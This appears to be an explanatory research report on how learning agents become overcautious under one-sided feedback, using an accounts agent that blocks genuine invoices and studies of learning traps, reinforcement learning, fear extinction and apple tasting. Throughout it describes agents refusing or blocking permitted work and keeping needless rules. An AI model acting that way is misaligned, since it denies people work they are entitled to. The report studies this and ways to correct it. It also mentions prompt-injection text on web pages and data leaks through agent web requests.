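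An agent may have seen a rare but serious threat only once. FGSE can create variations of that single episode without waiting for another attack, but someone has to know what a realistic variation looks like. If the verifier can't score the variations, the system can't measure any gain from the lesson and rejects it.

The limits also don't reflect how much harm each error does. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, blocking every invoice that matches a lesson can be worthwhile even if most are genuine, but FGSE would reject the lesson if its tests included even one of those genuine invoices. A milder response, such as phoning the supplier before paying, might pass because the genuine invoice would still get paid and the verifier would record no failure.

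## Why avoidance hides the evidence against it

No one can withdraw a bad lesson without first noticing that it is bad. If the accounts agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the company loses money and usually finds out, but if the agent blocks the caterer, no payment takes place and nothing in its records distinguishes the caterer from a fraudster. This is called one-sided feedback, where an agent learns the true outcome only when it acts, not when it avoids or blocks.

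| | Agent pays | Agent blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | Learns that the invoice was safe | Learns nothing |
| Fraudulent invoice | Learns that the invoice was a fraud | Learns nothing |

One-sided feedback can make an overcautious agent look excellent. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices, two of them fraudulent. It blocks 50, including one of the frauds, and pays the other 950. Its records include the one payment that went wrong, but not the fact that 49 of the blocked invoices were genuine. If the company counts every block as a fraud prevented, the agent seems to have stopped 50 of 51 frauds (98%), when it actually stopped one of two.

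Feedback in real companies is rarely so one-sided. The caterer may phone to ask for its money, and a bookkeeper can then correct the agent. But a small supplier may stop taking orders, and someone may leave without complaining after a guard model refuses their harmless question. Misses can also stay hidden, as when a guard lets a jailbreak through and nobody reports it. But where a miss costs money, people tend to notice it sooner than a false alarm, so most of the corrections an agent receives will make it more cautious.

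The main experiments on this problem tested people, computer models of human learning and reinforcement learning agents, rather than language agents.

### The hot stove effect

People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they stop collecting evidence about an option once it goes badly and never find out if it is better than it first appeared. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this bias the hot stove effect. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of a weekly lecture series. Someone who happens to hear the one boring talk in a good series may not come back, whereas someone who happens to hear the one good talk in a boring series will return and soon find out that it is boring.

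Suppose a purchasing agent compares prices on the websites of small suppliers. One visit in ten goes badly, perhaps because hidden text on the page leads the agent away from its task. A good visit is worth 1 and a bad one costs 3, so the average visit is worth 0.6 and the agent should keep going. If it instead gives up on all such sites after its first bad visit, the chance that it has quit within *n* visits is

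$$1 - 0.9^n$$

| Visits | Share of agents that have quit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

An agent that follows this rule makes ten visits on average, nine good and one bad, and gains 6. An agent that kept visiting after bad visits would gain about 60 over 100 visits.

The agents that quit also end up with false beliefs. One agent in ten quits after a single visit, with a record that is 100% bad. Averaged over all the agents, bad visits make up about 26% of an agent's record when it quits, although the true rate is 10%. The opposite mistake is corrected quickly. If 90% of visits to another kind of site go badly and an agent's first visit goes well, it will typically take only about one more visit for the agent to have a bad one.

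A rule that makes agents slower to quit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each agent keeps a running total of its gains and losses, and quits only when the total falls below zero. About a third of the agents would still quit for good at some point. Four in five of those would quit within their first three visits, before they had gained enough to offset a loss of 3, so an early loss is much more likely to make an agent quit than the same loss later.

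Even partial avoidance can hide the evidence against it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an option less often when they think poorly of it. These learners collect less evidence about the options they underrate, so they correct underestimates more slowly than overestimates.

Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learners adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably, because they then return to options that once went badly. But they also keep choosing options that really are bad, much as the deep Q-networks went over the edge again after they lost what they had learned about falling.

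### A trap that needs no bad luck

In the website example, chance misleads the agent, because the same kind of site is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Rich and Gureckis showed that people who pay attention to too few features can get stuck in much the same way even when every outcome is perfectly predictable.

In the experiment, 101 people recruited online played beekeepers. Each beehive held one of 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in their number of legs (two or six), markings (stripes or spots), wings (single or double) and whether they had antennae. The four dangerous varieties were those with a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a spotted body. The other two features were irrelevant. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one lost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

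Participants made 64 choices, meeting each variety four times. One group learned what was in every hive, including those they avoided, while the other learned this only for the hives they harvested.

A person in the second group could easily settle on a rule such as "avoid bees with six legs". This rule excludes all four dangerous varieties but also four of the 12 friendly ones, so the person earns 16 cents for every 16 hives instead of the possible 24. Because they never get stung again and never see the 8 cents they missed, they have no evidence that the rule is wrong. An accounts agent could make the same mistake by holding every invoice with new bank details, including those that a bookkeeper has already confirmed by phone.

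After the learning phase, both groups took a surprise test without feedback.

| | Saw what was in every hive | Saw only after harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 81.5% | 71.5% |
| Agreement with a one-feature rule | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share 25%) | 28.2% | 35.8% |
| Named the correct two features | 40.4% | 22.9% |

The second row gives the best evidence of a trap. It shows how closely each person's choices matched a rule based on just one of the relevant features. Someone who always followed the correct two-feature rule would score 0.75, because the two rules agree on 12 of the 16 varieties. The group with full feedback scored about 0.75, while the other group scored higher, which suggests that its members weren't just making more random errors. The last two rows give weaker evidence, since each difference narrowly missed the usual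 standard for statistical significance.

In the first 16 choices, people with limited feedback harvested more often than people with full feedback, apparently because harvesting was the only way to learn. They became too cautious later. The two groups earned similar amounts on the test, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested almost everything and kept getting stung.

### Which cases produce the feedback

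Rich and Gureckis also ran a computer model of human category learning on a similar task, 1,000 times under each of five conditions. The model normally learns which features to attend to. It quickly reached the best score when it received feedback on every case, but with feedback only on the cases it approached, it kept avoiding some good cases and never reached that score.

They then gave the model feedback on the same proportion of cases as before, but chose those cases at random. It developed no lasting bias, so the problem was which cases produced feedback, not how many. The model could learn the right rule once the feedback included cases it would have avoided. This suggests that an accounts agent might learn little about the caterer from another 1,000 paid invoices, but could learn a lot from the outcomes of a few blocked ones.

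Preventing the model from narrowing its attention also removed the trap, though the model then took longer to learn which cases to avoid. But when the model got feedback on every case, the same change made it do worse, because it overgeneralised from the dangerous cases. Narrowing attention usually helps limit false alarms by excluding irrelevant features, but it is harmful when the model ignores a feature that matters and then avoids the cases that would have shown why it matters.

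The simulations assume that a learner stores nothing when it avoids a case. Rich and Gureckis cite experiments suggesting that people may instead store an avoided case as though the expected outcome had happened, and they expect this to make the trap worse. A language agent that writes "fraud prevented" in its memory after every block would do the same, and would then treat each false alarm as evidence for blocking similar cases.

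### Attempts to free people from the trap

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. In their experiments with one-sided feedback, only about one person in five learned the correct two-feature rule, while about 45% settled on a single feature. They tried several changes that their theory predicted would help people escape the trap, but people still fell into it. They say the problem also affects machines, although their own evidence comes from people and simulations.

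*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which people already stuck in a learning trap watched a partner use the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most did not. If AI agents responded the same way, showing an overcautious agent a few correct decisions might not be enough to change its rule.

Willingness to explore seems to matter more. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschool and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and learned the task's true structure better. But exploring can also be harmful, because a child who keeps checking beehives gets stung more often.

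*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) reports that people often fell into the trap, but less often where losses were frequent, even when they had been told how common gains and losses were. Attacks on most deployed agents are rare, so if the finding carried over to these agents, a mistaken rule would be most likely to survive in ordinary use.

### Early penalties in reinforcement learning

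Reinforcement learning agents don't always become timid after something goes wrong. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) found that mice in a maze with a robot predator avoided it after a single encounter, while simulated agents typically needed several. But *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavy penalties can make such agents far too cautious.

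Researchers link this excess caution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's early experiences on what it learns later. An untrained agent makes many mistakes. If each one brings a severe penalty, the agent may learn to treat almost everything as dangerous before it has found any rewarding actions. It then explores less, so its new experiences come from a small part of its environment and can't correct its estimates of danger elsewhere.

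Mani and colleagues demonstrated this with a deep Q-network agent in Island Navigation, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Water ends the attempt with a penalty, and only the goal earns a reward. They used four layouts so that the agent couldn't just memorise a route.

After its early penalties, the agent gave low values to nearly all moves, whether or not water was nearby. It explored at first, then began stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. The game has no action for standing still, so this was the closest it could come to doing nothing. It rarely fell in, but it also did not reliably reach the goal.

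The researchers then gave a second agent one extra input, its distance from the nearest water. This agent learned to give low values to squares beside the water and high values to squares further away. It explored more of the island and learned the best route. Both agents faced the same penalties, so the penalties didn't make the first agent's caution unavoidable.

### Stricter limits and fresh starts

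In a harder task, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target angle without dropping it. Mani and colleagues trained the hand with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that seeks the most reward while keeping the expected number of failures per attempt under a set limit. The hand can drop the pen only once per attempt, so a limit of 0.01 allows roughly one drop in 100 attempts.

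As the researchers lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also got worse at turning it. At 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and didn't move. Agents with a limit of zero also learned nothing, so the researchers used 0.1 for their main tests.

Holding still may be reasonable under such a strict limit. A beginner can't turn the pen without sometimes dropping it, and an agent that knows of no safer way to turn it can satisfy the limit only by doing nothing. But an agent that never moves the hand can't learn to turn the pen safely. The test also can't show that early penalties in particular caused the hand to stay still, because a lower limit penalises failures more heavily throughout training.

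Earlier researchers had proposed resetting an agent during training to remove the influence of its first experiences. Mani and colleagues tried this with a deep Q-network. The agent failed significantly more often during training, and its performance did not improve significantly. A reset can erase what the agent has learned about real dangers along with its exaggerated caution, so it has to relearn those dangers by failing. For an accounts agent, the equivalent would be deleting everything it has learned about fraud so that it stops treating the caterer as a threat.

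### Estimating the distance to danger

Mani and colleagues address this by having the agent learn a measure similar to the distance to water that helped on the island. They add a separate network, the steps-to-cost model, which estimates how soon trouble is likely to follow from the agent's current situation.

After each attempt, the system goes back over every situation the agent passed through and labels it with the number of actions that remained before a failure. If no failure occurred, every situation gets the maximum label, called the safety horizon, which was 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. The network then trains to predict the labels by minimising

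$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{H_s} \mathbb{1}[\delta(s) = t]\, \log S_t(s)$$

δ(*s*) is the label for situation *s*, *H*<sub>s</sub> is the safety horizon, and *S*<sub>t</sub>(*s*) is the network's predicted probability of a failure in exactly *t* steps, except at the last step, *H*<sub>s</sub>, where it is the probability of staying safe throughout. The loss is small when the network's predicted probability of what happened was high.

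Suppose the agent has visited a square beside the water 20 times. It fell in on the next step five times and stayed safe for the whole horizon the other 15 times. The best prediction is then a 25% chance of failure in one step and a 75% chance of safety. Each safe visit lowers the estimated danger, but an agent that starts to avoid the square no longer gets that evidence.

The agent receives these probabilities as extra information about its situation. It can still enter risky places, and unlike Lipton and colleagues' fear model, the network does not reduce the agent's rewards. The agent can therefore learn to associate penalties with situations close to danger, instead of lowering its value estimates for every situation.

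The researchers added the network to four existing training methods and tested them on four simulated tasks. On average, scores rose and failures fell in every task. The table shows results on the pen task and a driving task for CPO and CRPO, a method that alternates between seeking reward and reducing failures.

| Training method | Pen: score | Pen: drops during training | Driving: success rate | Driving: collision costs |
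|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% | 2,715 |
| CPO with steps-to-cost | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% | 1,997 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% | 2,966 |
| CRPO with steps-to-cost | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% | 2,889 |

With CPO, the hand dropped the pen 28% less often and scored much higher, so it didn't become safer just by doing less. But the results varied a lot between runs. Each figure is the average of five runs, and the 47% success rate in driving has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

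The network also helped when an agent had to learn from camera images, which contain far more irrelevant detail than distance readings. In a navigation task, the average score rose from 2.5 to 8.1. The paper's table reports a 30% fall in the failure rate for this test, but a fall from 2.0 to 1.7, the rates listed, is 15%.

In another test, the researchers moved a steps-to-cost network from one navigation task to a different one. The agent with this network learned faster than one without any such network. But if the network stayed frozen, the agent eventually did worse than one whose network had learned in the new task from the start, because the dangers were in different places. Letting the transferred network keep learning removed this disadvantage.

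The remedy still leaves feedback one-sided. The network learns only from situations the agent enters, so if the agent stops going somewhere, the network's estimate for that place can't improve through new visits. The method works by keeping caution narrow enough that the agent continues to explore. It can also underestimate slow dangers. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in disaster, where the network would rate the entrance as safe because the harm is many steps away.

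### How sensitive a fear signal should be

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning agent taught to fear a danger it had not yet met. The agent navigates a simulated street scene called Sidewalk, where some moves end the attempt immediately but bring no penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no signal that these moves are bad.

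The researchers showed a memory network 38 short sequences of images in which an agent approached the danger and 38 in which it moved some other way. They compare this to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. As the new agent moves around, the network compares its last few views with the stored sequences. If the estimated match to danger exceeds a set threshold, the agent receives a penalty. The lower the threshold, the less closely the views need to resemble the danger examples to trigger the penalty.

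| Fear signal | Average steps before the attempt ended (maximum 150) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Based on single images | 61 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.057 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.082 |

Agents with the low or middle threshold lasted longer than those with the high one. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a low threshold keeps an agent safer but limits what it can do. They compare the effect to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people may come to treat irrelevant details as signs of danger.

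The data support only part of this conclusion. They show that the threshold affects how long an agent survives, but not which threshold strikes a good balance between safety and usefulness. The average reward was 0.001 or less for every version, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.769. None of these agents learned to reach the goal reliably, so a longer attempt mostly means that the agent stayed alive without reaching it. The paper also contradicts itself about the low threshold, reporting in one place that agents with this setting consistently found the goal and in another that they found it less often.

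In the version based on single images, the fear signal was active almost constantly, so the agent accumulated penalties just by staying alive. Ending the attempt kept the total penalty lowest and, surprisingly, the agent lasted only about half as long as one with no fear signal. When a fear signal is active everywhere, the agent can't escape it by moving somewhere safe, so the signal can drive the agent into the danger it was supposed to prevent.

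The agent's harmless walks don't correct this kind of fear. The memory network learned what danger looks like from the prepared examples, and the researchers describe no step in which it learns from situations that turn out to be safe.

### A simulated agent that takes detours

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a simulated agent that avoids places where something bad once happened. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid looking for food. It can see all the food but can't tell which items are poisonous. When it eats something poisonous, or finds little or no food, it marks the area with a bad memory. Its route planner then adds a penalty for crossing the marked squares.

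Howard shows two examples of what he calls phobia. In one, the agent takes 12 moves to reach its food when it could have taken 10. In the other, it walks five moves to one food cell instead of four to a nearer one. Food disappears once eaten, and new food appears at random elsewhere, so the agent can have a bad memory of cells where nothing harmful remains.

Much of this behaviour follows from the design. Howard wrote the penalty for bad memories into the planner, so the agent had to take a longer route whenever the penalty outweighed the extra distance. He also placed obstacles to force long journeys from one half of the grid to the other. The simulation illustrates how a remembered harm can distort later choices, but it is not evidence that agents develop phobias without such a rule.

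The detours are also small. In the first example, the bad memories along the longer route added up to 5.0, only slightly less than the 5.8 on the direct route. Howard calls the avoidance durable, but his two examples each show a single decision, and he gives no figures for how long the agent kept avoiding a place or how much food it missed. If the penalty never faded, the agent could keep taking the longer route indefinitely. It would still reach food each time, so nothing would prompt it to check whether the direct route had become safe.

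## Returning safely to avoided situations

When an agent avoids a situation, it doesn't find out whether the situation was harmless. The simplest way to find out is to check a random sample of the cases the agent blocked. Other methods let the agent return by itself, under supervision or in small steps. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematical models of learning, reinforcement learning agents and laboratory animals. Researchers have proposed several designs for language agents but have reported few results.

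### Auditing a sample of blocked invoices

Suppose the accounts agent has blocked 10,000 invoices. A bookkeeper picks 100 of them at random and phones the suppliers to check whether each invoice is genuine. If 90 are, an estimated 90% of all the blocks were false alarms. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the agent probably blocked between 8,400 and 9,600 genuine invoices. The sample has to be random because honest suppliers are probably more likely than fraudsters to complain about a block, so a bookkeeper who checked only the complaints would overestimate the share of false alarms.

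An agent may be right to avoid a group of invoices even if 90% of them are genuine. If paying a fraudulent invoice costs 100 times as much as refusing a genuine one, the agent should start paying the group only if the risk of fraud is below about 1%. Checking 100 invoices and finding them all genuine wouldn't establish this, since a group with a 2% risk would produce that result 13% of the time. It takes about 300 genuine invoices in a row to rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

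### Weighting the labels

The company might prefer to audit large invoices more often than small ones. The audited invoices would then no longer represent all the blocked ones, so the bookkeeper would have to weight each label by the inverse of that invoice's chance of being audited.

| Blocked invoices | Chance of an audit | Audited | Found genuine | Weight of each label | Estimated genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
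| 1,000 large | 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 9,000 small | 1% | 90 | 81 | 100 | 8,100 |
| All 10,000 | | 190 | 131 | | 8,600 |

The raw labels suggest that 69% of the blocks were false alarms, but the weighted estimate is 86%.

The same weights correct the data for retraining the agent. The average error over all *N* invoices is approximately

$$\hat{E} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

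*S* is the set of invoices with known outcomes, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's error on invoice *i*, and π<sub>i</sub> is the chance that its outcome would become known. A small blocked invoice counts 100 times if the bookkeeper picks it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. Paid invoices have a weight of 1, assuming that every fraud among them is discovered. If the agent also paid 90,000 invoices, the 190 audited ones would make up 0.2% of the unweighted training data. Weighting raises their share of the total weight to 10%, which matches the share of all invoices that were blocked.

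Large weights also magnify mistakes. If the bookkeeper mislabels one small invoice, the estimate moves by 100 invoices. Weighting can't correct for a group that has no chance of being audited, so every blocked invoice needs at least a small chance.

### The apple tasting problem

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) analyses one-sided feedback mathematically. The learner is like a person sorting apples who can identify a rotten one only by tasting it. Throwing away a good apple is a false alarm, and tasting a rotten one is a miss.

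Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate a bound from this work. Take a learner that hears the outcome of every case and makes at most *m* misses and *f* false alarms. A randomised version with one-sided feedback can keep its expected number of mistakes over *T* cases to at most

$$m + 2\sqrt{Tf}$$

The second term comes from a trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the learner accepts a random share *p* of the cases it would otherwise reject, these trials cause at most *pT* misses. Each mistaken rejection rule lasts for an average of 1/*p* false alarms before a trial exposes it, which adds *f*/*p*. The sum *pT* + *f*/*p* is smallest when *p* is √(*f*/*T*), which gives the formula.

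With 10,000 invoices, five misses and four false alarms, the best trial rate is 2% and the bound is 405 mistakes, compared with nine under full feedback. With a million invoices, the best trial rate falls to 0.2% and the bound rises to 4,005, though it is lower per invoice. The formula counts misses and false alarms equally. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best trial rate is ten times lower.

The number of mistakes also depends on what the agent has to learn. If exactly one supplier is a fraudster, the agent can pay everyone and make only one mistake. But its mistakes can grow with the square root of *T* when exactly one supplier is genuine, because it has to keep testing suppliers it has good reason to distrust.

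Choosing the order of the tests can greatly reduce mistakes. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner decide which case to try next. If all invoices below some unknown amount are genuine and all those above it are fraudulent, an agent that pays them from the smallest upwards makes one mistake, at the first fraud, and can then block the rest. If an adversary picks the order and amounts can take any value, no method can stop mistakes from growing in proportion to the number of invoices. But Devale and colleagues prove that choosing the order doesn't improve the square-root rate when only one supplier is genuine, because nothing indicates which supplier that is.

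### Responses between paying and blocking

The accounts agent doesn't have to choose between paying an invoice and blocking it.

| Response | What the agent learns | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a bookkeeper | Whether this invoice is genuine | The bookkeeper's time, or a wrong answer |
| Read the supplier's records | Whether the bank details have changed | Hostile text in the records, or leaking data through a web request |
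| Try the payment in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system | What the payment would do to the company's accounts | False reassurance, because the fraudster isn't in the copy |
| Pay a small part and phone the supplier | Whether the money reached the right company | The amount it paid |

If the agent asks about every doubtful case, the pattern of feedback reverses, and it learns most about the invoices it would have blocked. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues study this arrangement in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. Their learner gets feedback only when it declines to decide and passes the case to a check that uses more resources.

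People can't answer questions about every case forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can ask a mentor less and less often and still approach the mentor's performance, even if some mistakes are permanent. It asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on similar past cases. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If they vary along *n* dimensions, the bound on lost reward over *T* steps grows as

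$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constants, this gives an average loss per step, over a million steps, of 3% for one dimension but 53% for ten. The method also relies on a good measure of similarity. An agent that wrongly judges the caterer's invoice to be very similar to the fraud will treat the invoice as familiar and won't ask.

An agent with nobody to ask can decline to act wherever a mistake could be catastrophic and learn only elsewhere, as in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). The agent then never tests its caution in the most dangerous places.

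A web request that looks like harmless reading may leak data the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from read-only actions to those nobody can undo, such as sending information to outsiders. They replayed recorded runs of a language agent under different approval rules. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing would have required approval before 18 of those actions. Their own rule, which also treats web requests as a possible leak once the agent has read data, would have required it before all 29. On 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Nobody answered the approval requests, so the replay doesn't measure how many attacks people would have stopped.

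A sandbox is better at revealing accidents than deception. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that tests each countermeasure on a copy of the network to see, for example, whether the countermeasure would cut off a server that everything else needs. On its own, the agent can take only reversible steps, such as isolating an email, and it must supply a script for undoing each one. This also limits the harm from false alarms, because a harmless email can be released from isolation but may not be recoverable after deletion.

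*Planarian* (2026) saves the state of an agent's environment so that the agent can try something and then return to that state. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent returns to the earlier state but keeps a lesson about what went wrong. That lesson could be too broad, like any other note the agent keeps.

Reversibility is harder to achieve than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A payment fails the last condition once the fraudster withdraws the money. Restoring a saved file can also erase a colleague's later edits, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat an outside action unless there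 is a record of it. For example, the accounts agent could pay the same invoice twice.

### Measuring both harm and lost reward

Researchers who work on safe exploration study how a reinforcement learning agent can try new things without causing too much harm. Some recent work measures both how much the agent violates a safety limit and its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best safe policy.

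Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. Their method, SOOPER, lets the agent depart from that policy as long as

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

The first term is the harm so far, and the second is a pessimistic estimate of future harm, discounted by γ for each step already taken. The safety budget is *d*. When the sum reaches *d*, the agent switches to the cautious policy.

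The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so at first the agent often falls back on the cautious policy. Each attempt gives it more data, which shrinks the penalty and lets it go a little further next time. When it plans in simulation, it also gets a bonus for heading towards situations it is unsure about. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the agent will probably stay within the budget on every attempt while its average regret falls towards zero. They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal. After training, the car earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and it stayed within the budget throughout. The method needs a safe policy to start from, and the accounts agent has one because it can always hold a payment and ask.

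*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) reports a much less successful case. The best policy would have earned 1 point per attempt, but over 15,552 attempts the agent missed 15,382 of the 15,552 available points, about 99%. In a harder version, its best average reward was 0.021, and it exceeded its harm limit by a total of about 1,207. These totals cover the whole learning period, so an agent could have a poor total and still end up with a good policy. But the harder version shows that an agent can cause a lot of harm and learn very little from it.

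Studies also count violations differently. The low-rank study lets cautious attempts offset harmful ones, so an agent that goes over the limit by 1 on 100 attempts and under it by 1 on another 100 has a total of zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) allows some violations during exploration, but caution at one step can't cancel excess harm at another. The second measure is better for fraud, because later caution doesn't recover money the company has already lost.

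### Extinction and the return of fear

Extinction is an older psychological method for correcting a threat association. A person or animal repeatedly meets the danger signal without harm until the response fades. Exposure therapy for anxiety is based on this method, which works less well if the learner can keep avoiding the signal. Ball and Gunaydin describe experiments that prevented avoidance during extinction. Some animals went on avoiding afterwards, possibly out of habit. Similarly, the accounts agent could keep avoiding harmless situations if engineers corrected its estimate of the risk but left an old blocking rule in its guard model.

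Fear can also return after it has faded. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* lists three ways: after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), after a change of context (renewal), or after the shock occurs again by itself (reinstatement). In a typical renewal experiment, an animal learns to fear a tone in one box and goes through extinction in a second box. The fear comes back when the animal hears the tone in the first box again, so extinction can't have erased everything it learned.

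*Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) proposed that animals sort their experiences by latent cause, a hidden situation that explains what they observe. A long run of tones without shocks looks like a new situation, so the animal stores those experiences separately and leaves the old association between tone and shock intact. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a learner updates an old memory if its cause still explains what is happening, and forms a new one if no known cause does.

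An invented example shows how context affects the choice. During a wave of fraud, the accounts agent learned that 90% of invoices from new suppliers were fraudulent. Now it meets a genuine one. Either the wave is continuing and this is an exception, or the agent is in a new situation where, as far as it knows, half of such invoices are genuine. If it initially considers the old situation ten times as likely, the odds of a new one become

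$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.5$$

which is a probability of one in three. But suppose the invoice was part of an audit, and the agent expects audits for 10% of invoices in the old situation and 50% in the new one. The odds rise to 2.5, a probability of 71%. The agent will then probably learn that audited invoices are safe, and continue to block the others. To prevent this, audits should look as much like ordinary work as possible.

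If the theory is right, a gradual change should do more to alter the old association, because the learner has less reason to infer a new situation. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* tested this by making shocks after the tone less and less frequent instead of stopping them at once. Fear didn't return after this procedure, but it did after ordinary extinction and when shocks became more frequent. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* also found less spontaneous recovery in rats after gradual extinction. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to mix harmless look-alikes with real frauds during retraining.

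*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an alternative to the latent-cause explanation, in which memories of danger are easier to recall in new times and places than memories of safety. Under either explanation, success in one setting is weak evidence that the caution has disappeared in every setting.

The closest test in an artificial learner is a simulation in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, where a program that infers hidden situations shows renewal. Its designers built the program to explain renewal in animals, so the simulation doesn't show that a language agent would behave the same way. No published experiment seems to have taught a language agent a threat, corrected it in one setting and then counted false alarms in another.

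### Erasing a lesson or adding a condition

After an audit, the company can delete the agent's lesson or narrow it. Suppose 12 of the 100 audited invoices had new bank details and 10 of those 12 were fraudulent, while the other 88 were all genuine. If the same proportions held across the 10,000 blocked invoices, the two choices would have these results.

| Change to the lesson | Genuine invoices released | Frauds released |
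|---|---|---|
| Delete it | about 9,000 | about 1,000 |
| Apply it only to new bank details | about 8,800 | none found |

Adding the condition is better here. But with no frauds among 88 invoices, the true fraud rate could be as high as 3%, so a company with a 1% threshold would need a larger audit before releasing them all.

Deleting the lesson makes more sense than adding exceptions if the lesson was wrong from the start. If the agent mistakenly blamed the fraud on a poor scan, exceptions would only preserve a false rule. An exception can also depend on the wrong condition, such as whether a bookkeeper was watching. Offline tests can reveal some of these errors. Deleting the lesson and adding exceptions are both less drastic than a complete reset.

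### Attackers who exploit the tests

Attackers may take advantage of an agent that retries cases it would normally block. If the accounts agent pays 1% of the invoices it would normally block, a fraudster who sends 1,000 fake ones can expect ten payments. A bookkeeper's audit avoids this because the agent pays nothing until someone has checked the invoice. If the agent can learn only by paying, the company should cap the total it may spend on tests and make it hard to predict which invoices it will pay.

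The apple tasting bounds hold even if an adversary chooses every case. Random selection helps, though *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that a learner can do without it if it accepts more mistakes. Devale and colleagues estimate the difference as a factor of √log *T*, which is about 3 for 10,000 cases if we ignore constants. But the bounds count all mistakes equally, so paying a fake bill for 50 adds as much to the total as paying one for 50,000. The bound given earlier also assumes that one fixed rule separates good cases from bad.

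A fraudster who behaves well until trusted breaks that assumption. Of 1,000 new suppliers, 980 might be honest, 15 might cheat immediately and five might send 20 genuine invoices before cheating. After 20 invoices from each, the agent has found the 15 who cheated immediately. The other five fraudsters now make up 0.51% of the remaining 985 suppliers, compared with 0.50% of the original 1,000. The agent couldn't tell them from the honest suppliers because both groups had sent only genuine invoices.

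*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023) examines a related problem with one-sided feedback, in which applicants for loans or jobs alter their details to get accepted. A fraudster who stops writing "urgent" does the same thing. A patient fraudster is harder to catch because the early invoices contain nothing false.

The company can still limit the damage by checking dangerous actions regardless of the supplier's record. If every change of bank details requires a phone call, 20 genuine invoices don't help someone who later tries to redirect a payment. The call wouldn't catch a supplier who keeps the same account and sends a large bill for goods that never arrive. A limit of 1,000 on any payment without confirmed delivery would keep the loss to 1,000 per fake bill, but honest suppliers with larger bills would have to wait for confirmation.
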